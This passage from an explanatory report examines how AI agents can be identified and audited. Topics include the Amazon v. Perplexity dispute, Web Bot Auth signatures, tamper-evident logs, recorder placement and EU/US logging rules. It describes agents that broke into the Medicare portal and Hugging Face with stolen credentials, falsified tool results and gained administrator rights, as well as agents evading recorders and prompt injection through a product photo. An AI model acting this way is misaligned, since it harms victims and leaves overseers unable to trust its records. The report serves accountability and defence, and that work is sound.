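A fingerprint therefore identifies a version of some software, perhaps only until the next update. It also has to distinguish the Assistant from a customer using Comet by hand, since both use the same browser on the same computer. Amazon says it did this, but the quoted description gives no error rate, and mistakes would be costly because Amazon would turn away real customers.

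Amazon's records of which accounts Comet had accessed were probably incomplete, since it asked the court to make Perplexity identify them all. Perplexity may be able to do so, because the Assistant's screenshots and instructions pass through its servers. If Perplexity kept them, both companies could use the order number in a screenshot of a confirmation page to find the same purchase in their records.

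Amazon put its total losses at well over $260,000, including the cost of engineers' time. A small retailer could not afford that kind of investigation and would probably record the Assistant's visits as ordinary sales.

### Perplexity's answer

Perplexity mainly argues that the Assistant acts for the user, who is entitled to use the account. CX Dive reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of rejecting people's right to have an assistant. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity also said passwords stay on the customer's device, and that Amazon's real objection was commercial, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

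The Chrome string is weaker evidence of deception than it looks. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate established ones. Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string, and Brave does something similar much of the time. Like Comet, both are built on the same open-source code as Chrome. Chrome's own string contains the names of older rivals for the same reason.

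But compatibility doesn't explain everything Perplexity did. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. It could have kept Chrome's string for compatibility and added a separate header whenever the Assistant was acting. Amazon says other browsers with agents already distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. The update that followed the August block also suggests that Perplexity didn't want Amazon to recognize the Assistant, which is understandable, since Amazon would then have blocked it.

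### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet and any other AI agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Search Engine Journal, she found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court suspended the order before it took effect.

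At the appeal hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that the agent stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be the only one accessing Amazon. Educated Guesswork replies that this depends on how Perplexity built the product. A smaller model could run on the customer's computer and keep working without a connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would presumably object just as much.

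The same post also says that a browser's maker could send the browser instructions unrelated to the user's request. The traffic would still come from the customer's computer with the customer's cookie, so Amazon's log would look the same as for a normal purchase. The post doesn't accuse Perplexity of doing this. If it happened, an investigator would need Perplexity's record of what the user asked for and what instructions Perplexity sent back.

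On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order. Its main reason was that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The panel concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable.

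On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeals court had ruled only on the temporary ban, so the lawsuit returned to the district court. Amazon may still have other claims, because the panel limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and said nothing about whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

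In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says that courts may now examine how much a provider does to help its users. If it does too much, a court could treat the provider as the one acting, but nobody yet knows how much help is too much.

The panel also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. To enforce terms about agents, Amazon would have to know which customers had used one. Unless agents identified themselves, it would again have to compare fingerprints, and would be using them to accuse its own customers.

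### One signed request, from key to check

Web Bot Auth lets automated visitors identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to fake than a browser string. It is a proposal under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It builds on an existing IETF standard for signing web requests.

Suppose the developer in the pump case had used it:

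1. The developer generates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent submits the form, the developer's software writes a short text. It contains the supplier's domain name, the location of the key directory, the time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, a label for this kind of signature and, optionally, a random number.
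3. The software signs the text with the private key. It adds the signature to the request's headers, along with a list of what the signature covers.
4. The supplier's server reads the headers, rejects the signature if it has expired, and gets the public key from the developer's directory or from a saved copy.
5. The server rebuilds the text from the request it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
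6. The supplier decides what to do with the request. A valid signature doesn't oblige it to accept an order for forty pumps.

In symbols, if m is the text, the developer calculates

s = Sign(private key, m)

and the supplier checks whether

Verify(public key, m, s) = true.

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes the check. If someone copied the signature into a request to another shop, the check would fail because the rebuilt text would contain the other shop's domain name.

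If the signature is going to serve as evidence, how long it lasts matters. The supplier's clock runs 100 seconds fast, so when the agent signs at 14:03:22, the clock on the supplier's server will read 14:05:02. If the signature lasts only a minute, the server will reject it as expired even though it is genuine. A longer lifetime solves this but gives anyone who copies the signature more time to reuse it.

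In its basic form, the signature covers the name of the site but not the contents of the form. The supplier could prove that the developer's key had signed a request to its website, but not that the request was for forty pumps. It could prove that only if the developer's software included the page requested and a fingerprint of the form's contents in the signed text. If both sides log the random number, they can match one request exactly, without relying on a confirmation number or a clock.

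Comet's requests come from customers' computers, so Perplexity would have to decide where to keep the private key that signs them. If it put one key in every copy of the browser, a skilled user could extract it and sign anything in Perplexity's name. If it kept the key on its own servers, each request would have to wait for a signature, and Perplexity would learn about every signed visit. It already receives screenshots when the Assistant is working, so the extra loss of privacy might be small. But after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Perplexity's lawyers might hesitate to let its servers approve each request, because this would make the company look more involved in the access.

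### An ID for each instance

A Web Bot Auth signature identifies whoever controls the key, which will often be a company with millions of agent runs. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and several co-authors proposed a more specific ID for an instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Information about the instance would be available to those who deal with it. They compared this to an aircraft ID, which can refer to a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other aircraft of the same type.

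An AI agent's ID could link to its deployer, any safety certification, and records of incidents involving the same system. A supplier could check these before accepting an order. If the order was a mistake, the deployer could use the ID to look up the run. The two proposals could work together, since a signature could cover the ID and stop anyone from altering it on the way.

The identifiers in this section answer different questions:

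| Identifier | Which software or operator? | Which run? | Which person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's string, as Comet sends it | Misleading | No | No |
| Amazon's fingerprint of Comet | Comet, perhaps until an update | No | No |
| Customer's login cookie | No | No | The account holder, if nobody else is using the account |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Whoever controls the key | Only if both sides log a unique value | No |
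| Instance ID | The system and its deployer | Yes | Only through the deployer's records |

Amazon already knew which customer's account the Assistant was using, but wanted to know which software was acting. In the pump case, the supplier needed all three answers, but in the end it mostly needed a person to telephone. A standard that identifies software may be enough for a large shop that wants to filter traffic but of little use to someone investigating a single mistake.

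### Agents that do not sign

Agents that cause trouble may be the least likely to sign their requests. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked from another company's sandbox with stolen credentials. Even if OpenAI's harness had signed every ordinary web request, it would not have signed the requests from that sandbox, because it didn't control the machine.

Signatures would help more when an agent misbehaves through tools it is supposed to use. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, for example, was allowed to use the web. If OpenAI had signed all web requests as they left its test environment, the requests used in the intrusion would have carried its signature. Services Australia might still have missed the intrusion, but once it started looking, it could have identified OpenAI from its own records, provided it had kept the signatures. Standard web logs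 generally don't record them.

The signing should therefore happen outside the agent's control, in the harness or at the network's edge. An agent that can reach the private key could sign requests its operator never approved, or pass the key to other agents. Signing at the edge is difficult because most web traffic is encrypted before it gets there, so the operator has to let the gateway decrypt the requests or route them through a tool that can add the signature first.

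Supporters of signing can reply that a missing signature would become suspicious once most legitimate agents sign. This holds only for traffic that is obviously automated. People don't sign their requests, so an unsigned agent that resembles a person, such as Comet, would still look like a customer using Chrome.

For the same reason, it is hard to measure what share of agent requests are signed. A site can count signed requests, but it also needs to know how many unsigned requests come from agents. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 signed requests and 99,000 unsigned ones that seem to come from people. If agents sent 1 percent of the unsigned requests, about half of all agent requests were signed (1,000 of 1,990). If they sent 10 percent, about 9 percent were signed (1,000 of 10,900). The shop's logs would look the same in both cases. A delivery network could count signed requests across many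 sites, but it would have the same trouble with unsigned ones.

### Valid credentials with the wrong name

A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key. If a thief copies the key, the thief's requests will pass as the owner's until the owner removes the key from its directory, and perhaps longer at sites that saved the old directory. Attackers already use stolen keys to run AI models at other people's expense, so they will probably try to steal signing keys too.

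The owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft quickly. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine*, cite estimates that companies have more than 80 machine identities, such as service accounts and access keys, for every human one. They recommend credentials that a system issues for one task and cancels when the task ends. A stolen key that expires in ten minutes is much less useful to a thief, but the company needs a reliable system to issue new ones. An attacker who controls that system can get as many keys as they like.

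Requests are also harder to attribute when agents delegate work to other agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that these handoffs rarely have cryptographic verification. If a customer's agent delegates to a shopping agent, which delegates to a delivery agent, the last agent's signature identifies the agent that contacted the website but not whom it was acting for. The website could trace the request back to the customer only if each agent passed on signed proof of its instructions.

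Genuine credentials can still mislead an investigator about who chose a purchase. Educated Guesswork explains that an attacker could hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon. When the Assistant processes the photo, it might follow them and buy something the customer never asked for. The cookie would correctly identify the customer and a signature would identify Perplexity, but neither the customer nor Perplexity chose the purchase. To establish that, an investigator would have to compare the customer's instructions with what the model read on the page. If the agent had identified itself, Amazon would at least know which company to ask for those records.

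### Tracking and exclusion

If a company uses one key for all its signatures, they reveal little about its customers. If each copy of a browser had its own key, every website could recognise that copy on every visit, as if it carried a cookie that the user could not delete. Websites could then compare their records and follow a person's agent from shop to shop. Both investigators and advertisers would find separate keys much more useful than a single company key.

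One compromise is to give every run a new ID that only the deployer can connect to a customer. A website could then report a run without knowing who the customer is, as a witness can report a car's number plate without knowing who owns the car. The deployer would reveal the customer's name only for a good reason, such as a court order. This protects privacy reasonably well, but the website again depends on the deployer to identify the customer, which is possible only for as long as the deployer keeps its list of IDs.

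The harder problem is probably that sites could use identification to exclude competitors' agents. Amazon has legitimate reasons to recognise agents. It cites security, and it charges advertisers for showing ads to people, so it has to leave agents' visits off the bill. But it earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land, and an agent that ignores sponsored products threatens that income. A rule that agents must identify themselves would make it easy for Amazon to block competitors' agents and admit its own.

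In their brief, McSherry and colleagues give examples of useful tools that websites might exclude. Comparison-shopping services help customers find a better price elsewhere, and companies have tried for decades to stop them with anti-hacking law. ProPublica reporters investigated Amazon with a program that imitated a customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. If the program had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. McSherry and colleagues also worry that a website that can choose its visitors' software could refuse screen readers and password managers.

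Other retailers may be more welcoming. PPC Land quotes the payments consultant Chris Jones, who found that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were keen to deal with agents. These merchants may trust a signed agent more than an anonymous one, so identification could help an agent get in. But a signature from a new company would mean little until somebody decided to trust it. If a few large content delivery networks kept the lists of trusted agents, they would have a lot of power over which new agents could use the web.

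Educated Guesswork objects to letting a website dictate what software its visitors use. If Amazon's terms can require an agent to identify itself so that Amazon can block it, another site's terms could require the same of ad blockers. Goldman thinks websites need some legal way to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more control than they need.

A narrower rule would avoid some of these objections. Chan and his co-authors think IDs are most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, for example when it makes a financial transaction or contacts real people. Under such a rule, an agent could read public product pages anonymously but would have to identify itself to place an order. The rule would not affect ProPublica's program, which collected product pages.

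Even this rule would stop some valuable research. McSherry and colleagues cite a study that used automated browsers to send inquiries to Airbnb hosts. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. The researchers were contacting real people, so the rule would have required an ID, and hosts who knew they were dealing with a program might have answered differently. An exception for research could allow such studies if the researchers registered the ID with a university or regulator and kept it hidden from the site. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards as missing infrastructure. Whoever writes those standards will have to decide who may see an ID as well as what it contains.

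## Tamper-evident audit trails: how they work and what they cannot prove

If the agent in the pump case had identified itself, the supplier could have asked the developer for its records. But the developer writes and stores those records, and might want to change an embarrassing entry before handing them over. An agent or intruder with access to the machine might also change an entry. Someone who checks a tamper-evident log can detect such changes, but the log doesn't prevent them.

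### Three entries in a chain

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose the developer's log of the pump reservation has three entries. The software hashes the first entry, and then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash:

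h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Someone then changes the number of pumps in entry 2 from 40 to 4. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

| Entry | Original hash | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens the guest form | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Agent reserves 40 pumps, changed to 4 | b920 | 05fa |
| 3. Agent receives a confirmation number | e46d | 91c3 |

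If the stored hashes stay the same, the change is easy to detect, because entry 2 no longer produces b920. Replacing b920 with 05fa creates a mismatch at entry 3 instead. But the developer can recompute all the later hashes too, which gives a consistent chain ending in 91c3. Only someone who had kept a copy of e46d could then tell that the log had changed. A hash chain therefore reveals tampering by the log's owner only if somebody else holds a recent hash.

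### From a chain to a tree

Checking a long chain is slow, because the proof that one entry belongs to it has to cover all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes every entry, then joins and hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

left = H(a ‖ b)

right = H(c ‖ d)

root = H(left ‖ right)

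To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the developer gives the supplier the entry and two hashes, *a* and *right*. The supplier hashes the entry to get *b*, combines *a* and *b* to get *left*, combines *left* and *right*, and compares the result with the root it already has. This check, called an inclusion proof, doesn't require the supplier to see the other three entries.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Fourteen hashes are enough for a log of 16,384 (2¹⁴) entries, and 15 are enough for 32,768. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, so a proof for a log of that size needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes each.

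In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted Merkle trees, which were already well known, to logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, their proof that an event is present takes 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. They also showed how to prove that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one. If the four-entry log above grows to eight entries, the new root is made by hashing the old root together with the root of the four new entries. An auditor who kept the old root needs only the root of the new entries to check that the new log still contains the old one.

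Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It uses essentially the same tree, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *RFC 9162*. A website's owner can watch these logs for certificates issued in the site's name without permission.

### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A dishonest developer could keep two versions of its log, one with 40 pumps and one with 4. It could give the supplier the root of the first and a regulator the root of the second. Each version would pass every check described so far, and the supplier and the regulator would discover the deception only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues concede that the operator of a certificate log could do this, so users have to treat the operator as a trusted third party.

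A witness is an outside party that routinely makes this comparison. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a log's latest root only after checking that the root is consistent with those the witness signed before. One honest witness is enough to show that the owner hasn't rewritten the log that witness saw. Users can insist on signatures from several witnesses to make sure everyone sees the same log.

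If users require N signatures from a pool of M witnesses, two conflicting roots must have at least 2N − M signers in common. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of 10, the owner would have to persuade at least five witnesses to sign both roots. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the devices are less independent than 15 separately run witnesses would be.

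Witnesses don't read the entries, so a developer can keep its log private, but a witness will also sign the root of a log whose entries are nonsense.

### What else a record needs

A log can be tamper-evident and still lack the facts an investigator wants. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes five dimensions of an agent's auditability and proposes ways to measure each.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Main measure |
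|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions on record, and share of the necessary details for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases on record, including retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent break a rule? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
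| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

The first dimension has two measures because a log can include every action but few details about each. Suppose a log contains all ten of the purchasing agent's relevant actions, but each entry has only the tool's name and the time, and lacks the arguments, the result and the caller. The log then has complete coverage (10/10) but only 40 percent of the details (2/5). A reader could tell that the agent had submitted a form but not that it had asked for forty pumps.

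A log can also lack the information needed to check a rule. If the developer requires a person to approve every order from a real supplier, but the log has no field for approvals, it can't show whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues give such cases a third verdict, "undecidable", alongside compliance and violation.

The measures are useful for comparing designs in a test, where the researchers know everything the agent did. They are harder to use in a real investigation, because to calculate the share of actions the log covers, an auditor needs to know how many are missing, which is often what the auditor is trying to find out. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for phases, and they don't say what scores would be good enough.

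### Existing agent software

Nian and colleagues assess 11 earlier benchmarks, tools and frameworks against their five dimensions. None covers all five, and only two protect their records with cryptography. The one with the strongest protection records the stages of a model's life, such as training and deployment, but not an agent's tool calls or retries.

They also draw on a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which write software. A program called Agent Audit searched the code for security weaknesses, reported 617, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They argue that software this insecure probably can't produce trustworthy records.

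That is plausible, but the scan counted security weaknesses and didn't test any logs. The number may also be too high. When a later version of Agent Audit scanned OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, it reported 680 findings and then automatically classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberately permissive treatment of extensions, so the same rate may not apply to the other projects. The comparison of the 11 earlier works is better evidence that agent logs lack protection.

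### The cost of recording before execution

Nian and colleagues use Aegis to show that better records are practical. Aegis is a program that intercepts a model's tool calls before they run. It examines each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also adds a signed entry to a hash-chained log.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay. Adding 8.3 milliseconds to each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face campaign would have added about two and a half minutes over four and a half days.

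Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). An attacker who knew about Aegis might get past it. For evidence, a wrong decision matters less than a missing entry, because Aegis records each call whether it allows or blocks it. A bigger gap is that it usually records only the session and the program that made the call, not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

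### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes only the agents' finished text survives, for instance when somebody has pasted it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a way to identify which agent wrote each part. While an agent writes, the software slightly shifts its word choices according to a secret key. An auditor with a register of the keys can later look for each agent's pattern.

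The experiments covered groups of four to six agents, arranged in a line, around a central agent or in a tree. Nian and colleagues report that the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. The sections it recovered overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84 percent, and the order of handoffs it recovered scored 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the true order.

The researchers then damaged the evidence by removing agents' names, reshuffling the boundaries between their turns or replacing sensitive details with placeholders. With all names removed, the method identified agents correctly 21.5 to 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods. Random guessing among four agents would be right 25 percent of the time, so the method would be no better than chance if the score simply counted correct labels. The other methods' near-zero scores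 suggest that the measure is stricter, but the result is still much too weak to establish responsibility by itself.

The method also recovers only who wrote what, not which tools the agents used. It wouldn't have helped the pump supplier, because the developer would have had to set up the keys beforehand and the form contained only a few words. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who tries to remove the pattern.

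Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three kinds of evidence (the scan, Aegis and the recovery experiments) come from their own tools, and that they haven't fully audited one working system. They also warn against protecting a log too late. A signature on OpenAI's copy of the message board, for example, could show only that nobody had changed the copy since the signing.

### Agent Flight Recorder

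In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and measured a system that adds protection against an owner who keeps two logs. Each entry records the proposed action, the safety checks, any human approval, what ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the version of the code, and who delegated the task. The recorder chains the entries and puts every hundred into a Merkle tree. It publishes each tree's root, linked to the previous root, on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite.

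The published root serves the same purpose as a witness's signature, but the parties to a dispute don't have to agree on a witness beforehand. They do need to know which blockchain account is the developer's official one, because otherwise the developer could publish a second log from another account.

The researchers altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed changed or deleted entries at nine of them, but missed the last entry because no later hash depends on it. Adding the Merkle tree revealed all ten. In these tests, the attacker evidently left the later hashes unchanged, but the log's owner could recompute them. When the researchers made a complete second version of the log with consistent hashes, only the published roots exposed it.

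| | Aegis | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| What the timing covers | Checking the call, deciding and recording | Recording only |
| Median time per action | 8.3 milliseconds | 0.048 milliseconds |
| Test data | 1,000 tool calls | Mostly synthetic logs; 38 events from real agent runs |
| Protection | Hash chain and signatures | Hash chain, Merkle tree and published roots |
| Can it expose a second version of the log? | Only if someone compares the two | Yes, if the official account is known |

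The times cover different work, so comparing them doesn't show which recorder is faster. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that their full system adds 48 microseconds, but that includes the 20 microseconds an unprotected log took, so the protection adds about 28. An entry takes 512 bytes instead of 272. Publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain and nearly $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. At the lower price, publishing the roots for the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face would cost about 40 cents.

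In other systems, too, recording takes far fewer resources than running a model. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its protected log was 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list, but could still record about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. *Soei* (2026) stored five months of one developer's agent activity, 42,398 events, in about 15 megabytes.

Structured entries also make a log easier to search. In one invented incident, a text search of the ordinary log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct match. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with a very basic log, so an experienced investigator with better tools might see a smaller benefit.

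### Where the recorder must sit

Transcripts in the OpenAI investigation contained tool results that agents had falsified. A hash chain would have preserved those results as faithfully as the true ones, so a recorder has to collect evidence where the agent can't interfere with the collection.

*PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, labels each record by who determined its contents. A result that the agent reports counts as the agent's own claim, even if the agent assigns it a higher grade. A result received directly from a gateway does get a higher grade. An investigator can then weigh the two kinds of record differently.

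| Position of the recorder | What it can record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own sandbox | Commands and their reported results | The truth, if the agent alters the results or the log |
| At a gateway between the agent and its tools | Calls, arguments and results that pass through | Actions that take another route |
| In the operating system's kernel | Tool calls, below the level of the agent's software | Actions on other machines, or after an agent takes over the kernel |
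| At the edge of the network | Connections to the outside | The contents, if the traffic is encrypted |

The gateway is probably the best main place to record an agent's actions, because it can capture enough detail to explain them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that logs every call, the decision to allow or refuse it, and an ID for tracing it through other systems. *Governed MCP* (2026) places the recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where writing an entry takes less than a microsecond. A developer could record at more than one position and compare the logs. A connection in the egress log with no matching call at the gateway would suggest that an agent had bypassed the gateway.

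The recorder also needs its own machine and credentials, because an agent with administrator rights, like the ones OpenAI's agents gained, could alter any log on the same machine. If the hashes have already gone to a witness, the agent can destroy old entries but can't change them unnoticed. It can also add new false entries, because no tamper-evident log protects what software writes after an intruder takes full control of it.

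It also matters whether an action is recorded before or after it happens. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that must declare what data it will send, and to whom, and wait for a separate ledger to confirm the entry before sending the data. Under the same rule, an agent could not act if the recorder failed. Developers may dislike the interruptions, but without the rule an agent could avoid leaving a record by crashing the recorder.

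### Missing entries and unanswered questions

Even a well-placed recorder can't log an action that bypasses it. An agent might start a program on someone else's computer that continues to act after the agent's last tool call. Or the developer might run some agents without the recorder. In both cases the hashes would match and the witnesses would sign, because no recorded entry would have been changed or removed.

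Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the developer was using the published version of the recorder, though not that every agent went through it. They haven't built this yet. The affected party's own records provide another check. If the supplier has a confirmation number that appears nowhere in the developer's log, either the log is incomplete or the agent belonged to someone else.

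That check requires the supplier to know which developer to ask, and the developer to answer. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because its logs are public and website owners can search them for their sites' names. Agents' logs contain too much private information to be made public. But a developer could let website owners prove that they control a site and then ask for records of any actions agents had taken there.

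Crosby and Wallach offer a way to check that the answer is complete. The log's owner adds a label to each entry, such as the website involved, and includes a summary of the labels in every hash up to the root. If the summary for a branch of the tree doesn't include the supplier's site, the supplier can rule out the whole branch without seeing the entries. If the developer omits a labelled entry, the proof fails, but the developer could still have left out the label or given the wrong one. The supplier would also have to ask every developer separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a common standard for such logs across companies, but leave it to future work.

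### Committing now and disclosing later

A developer can fix the contents of its log now without showing them to anyone. It publishes a commitment, a hash that reveals nothing useful about the entry but lets people check the entry later. In the pump case, this could work as follows:

1. As the agent submits the form, the recorder generates a long random number, called a salt. It hashes the salt together with the tool call and puts the result in the log as the commitment. It encrypts the full call and stores it separately. It does the same with the supplier's reply.
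2. Every hour, the developer sends the log's latest root to outside witnesses, who sign it.
3. Three weeks later, the supplier contacts the developer with the confirmation number. The developer searches its stored records and finds the two entries.
4. The developer sends the supplier both entries, their salts and an inclusion proof for each.
5. The supplier recalculates the two commitments and follows the proofs to the signed root.

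The supplier now knows that the developer recorded these contents within about an hour of the reservation and hasn't changed them since, but it has learned nothing about the thousands of other entries.

In symbols, the commitment in *PCM* is roughly

c = HMAC(s, H(tool, arguments))

where s is a 32-byte salt and HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret value with a text before hashing. Without the salt, anyone who saw the commitment could try reservations for one pump, two pumps and so on until the hash matched. *PCM* gives the salt to the agent, which makes sense if the agent has to prove something to another agent. For investigations, the developer should keep a copy, because an agent that had misbehaved could lose it.

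Agent Flight Recorder uses encryption keys for the same purpose. A master key generates a key for each batch of entries, and the batch key generates a key for each entry. The developer can hand over the keys to three entries in a batch of a hundred without revealing the other 97. But if a court orders the developer to hand over the batch key, all hundred become readable. To limit disclosure, the order has to specify entries rather than batches.

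How much the developer should reveal depends on who is asking. The supplier needs the entries that concern its own website. An investigator who wants to know why the agent acted, or whether the developer ignored a warning, needs complete runs and probably some of the developer's internal messages. A court may need the same material and evidence that the log's times are right. *Mandato* (2026) suggests timestamps from a provider that meets certain EU standards, because EU law then presumes that the stamped records are intact.

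Selective disclosure also lets the developer leave out relevant entries. It could open the entry for the reservation and withhold one in which the agent noticed that the supplier was real. If the entries have visible sequence numbers, the supplier can see that it received numbers 41 and 43 but not 42. The supplier still can't tell whether 42 matters, so somebody it trusts may have to read the whole run.

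### Reasons for withholding the rest

Protecting other people's personal data is a good reason to withhold entries about them. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log is a particularly bad place to store such data, since deleting an entry breaks the chain. If the log contains only commitments, the developer can delete the data without breaking the chain. With Agent Flight Recorder, however, deleting one entry's key isn't enough, because the batch key can regenerate that key. Once the data is deleted, the commitment proves only that an entry existed.

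Passwords and access keys are a more immediate danger. *Soei* found 1,326 records with apparent credentials in 16 of 45 sessions, including 208 that closely matched the format of real access tokens. Agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. *Soei* filters out these strings before storing anything, and its own log contained none.

But the filter could remove the evidence that links two companies' records, such as the stolen credentials that linked OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. A recorder could instead replace each credential with its unsalted hash, so that the victim could hash its own credentials and look for a match. This is safe for long random keys, which nobody can guess, but not for short passwords or customers' names.

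Security is a strong reason not to publish some log entries, but a poor reason to keep them from the victim. Publishing the details of the Medicare flaw before it was fixed would have helped other intruders, but Services Australia needed those details to fix it. Once the victim has fixed the flaw, the case for secrecy is much weaker, unless other organisations have the same flaw.

Trade secrets deserve the least weight when a log entry records requests to the victim's own server, since the victim already received them. The developer has a better claim to protect its instructions and the model's reasoning, which competitors could learn from. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log, partly because model providers may forbid customers to record it. But investigators may need it, as they did in the Hugging Face case. The developer could therefore commit to the reasoning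 as well and show it only to an investigator who has promised confidentiality.

These reasons concern only when, and for whom, the developer should open an entry. They don't justify refusing to make commitments, because a salted hash reveals almost nothing and takes few resources to produce. The developer still holds the keys, so if it refuses to open an entry, the supplier has a 32-byte hash it can't read and needs a contract or a law that obliges the developer to open the entry.

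## Logging and incident-reporting rules in the EU and US states

The supplier in the pump case has no contract with the developer, so it needs a law that requires the developer to disclose its log. Lawmakers have written several rules about AI logs and incidents, but mostly for regulators, and the incident reports go to government offices.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems with sensitive uses and general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how developers can meet the Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models. In the United States, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

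### Who must keep logs, and who may read them

The AI Act has the clearest logging duty among these rules, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and follow how the systems perform in use. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't list what each log entry must contain.

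Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same. The duty covers only logs under their own control and lasts at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months would have been long enough for the run that broke into the Medicare portal, which OpenAI found after 54 days, but not for Anthropic's January incident, which the company found about seven months later.

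Under Article 21, a national authority can obtain the provider's logs by giving reasons for its request. An affected company can't use this article itself, so it would have to persuade an authority to ask, and it might not know which provider the authority should approach.

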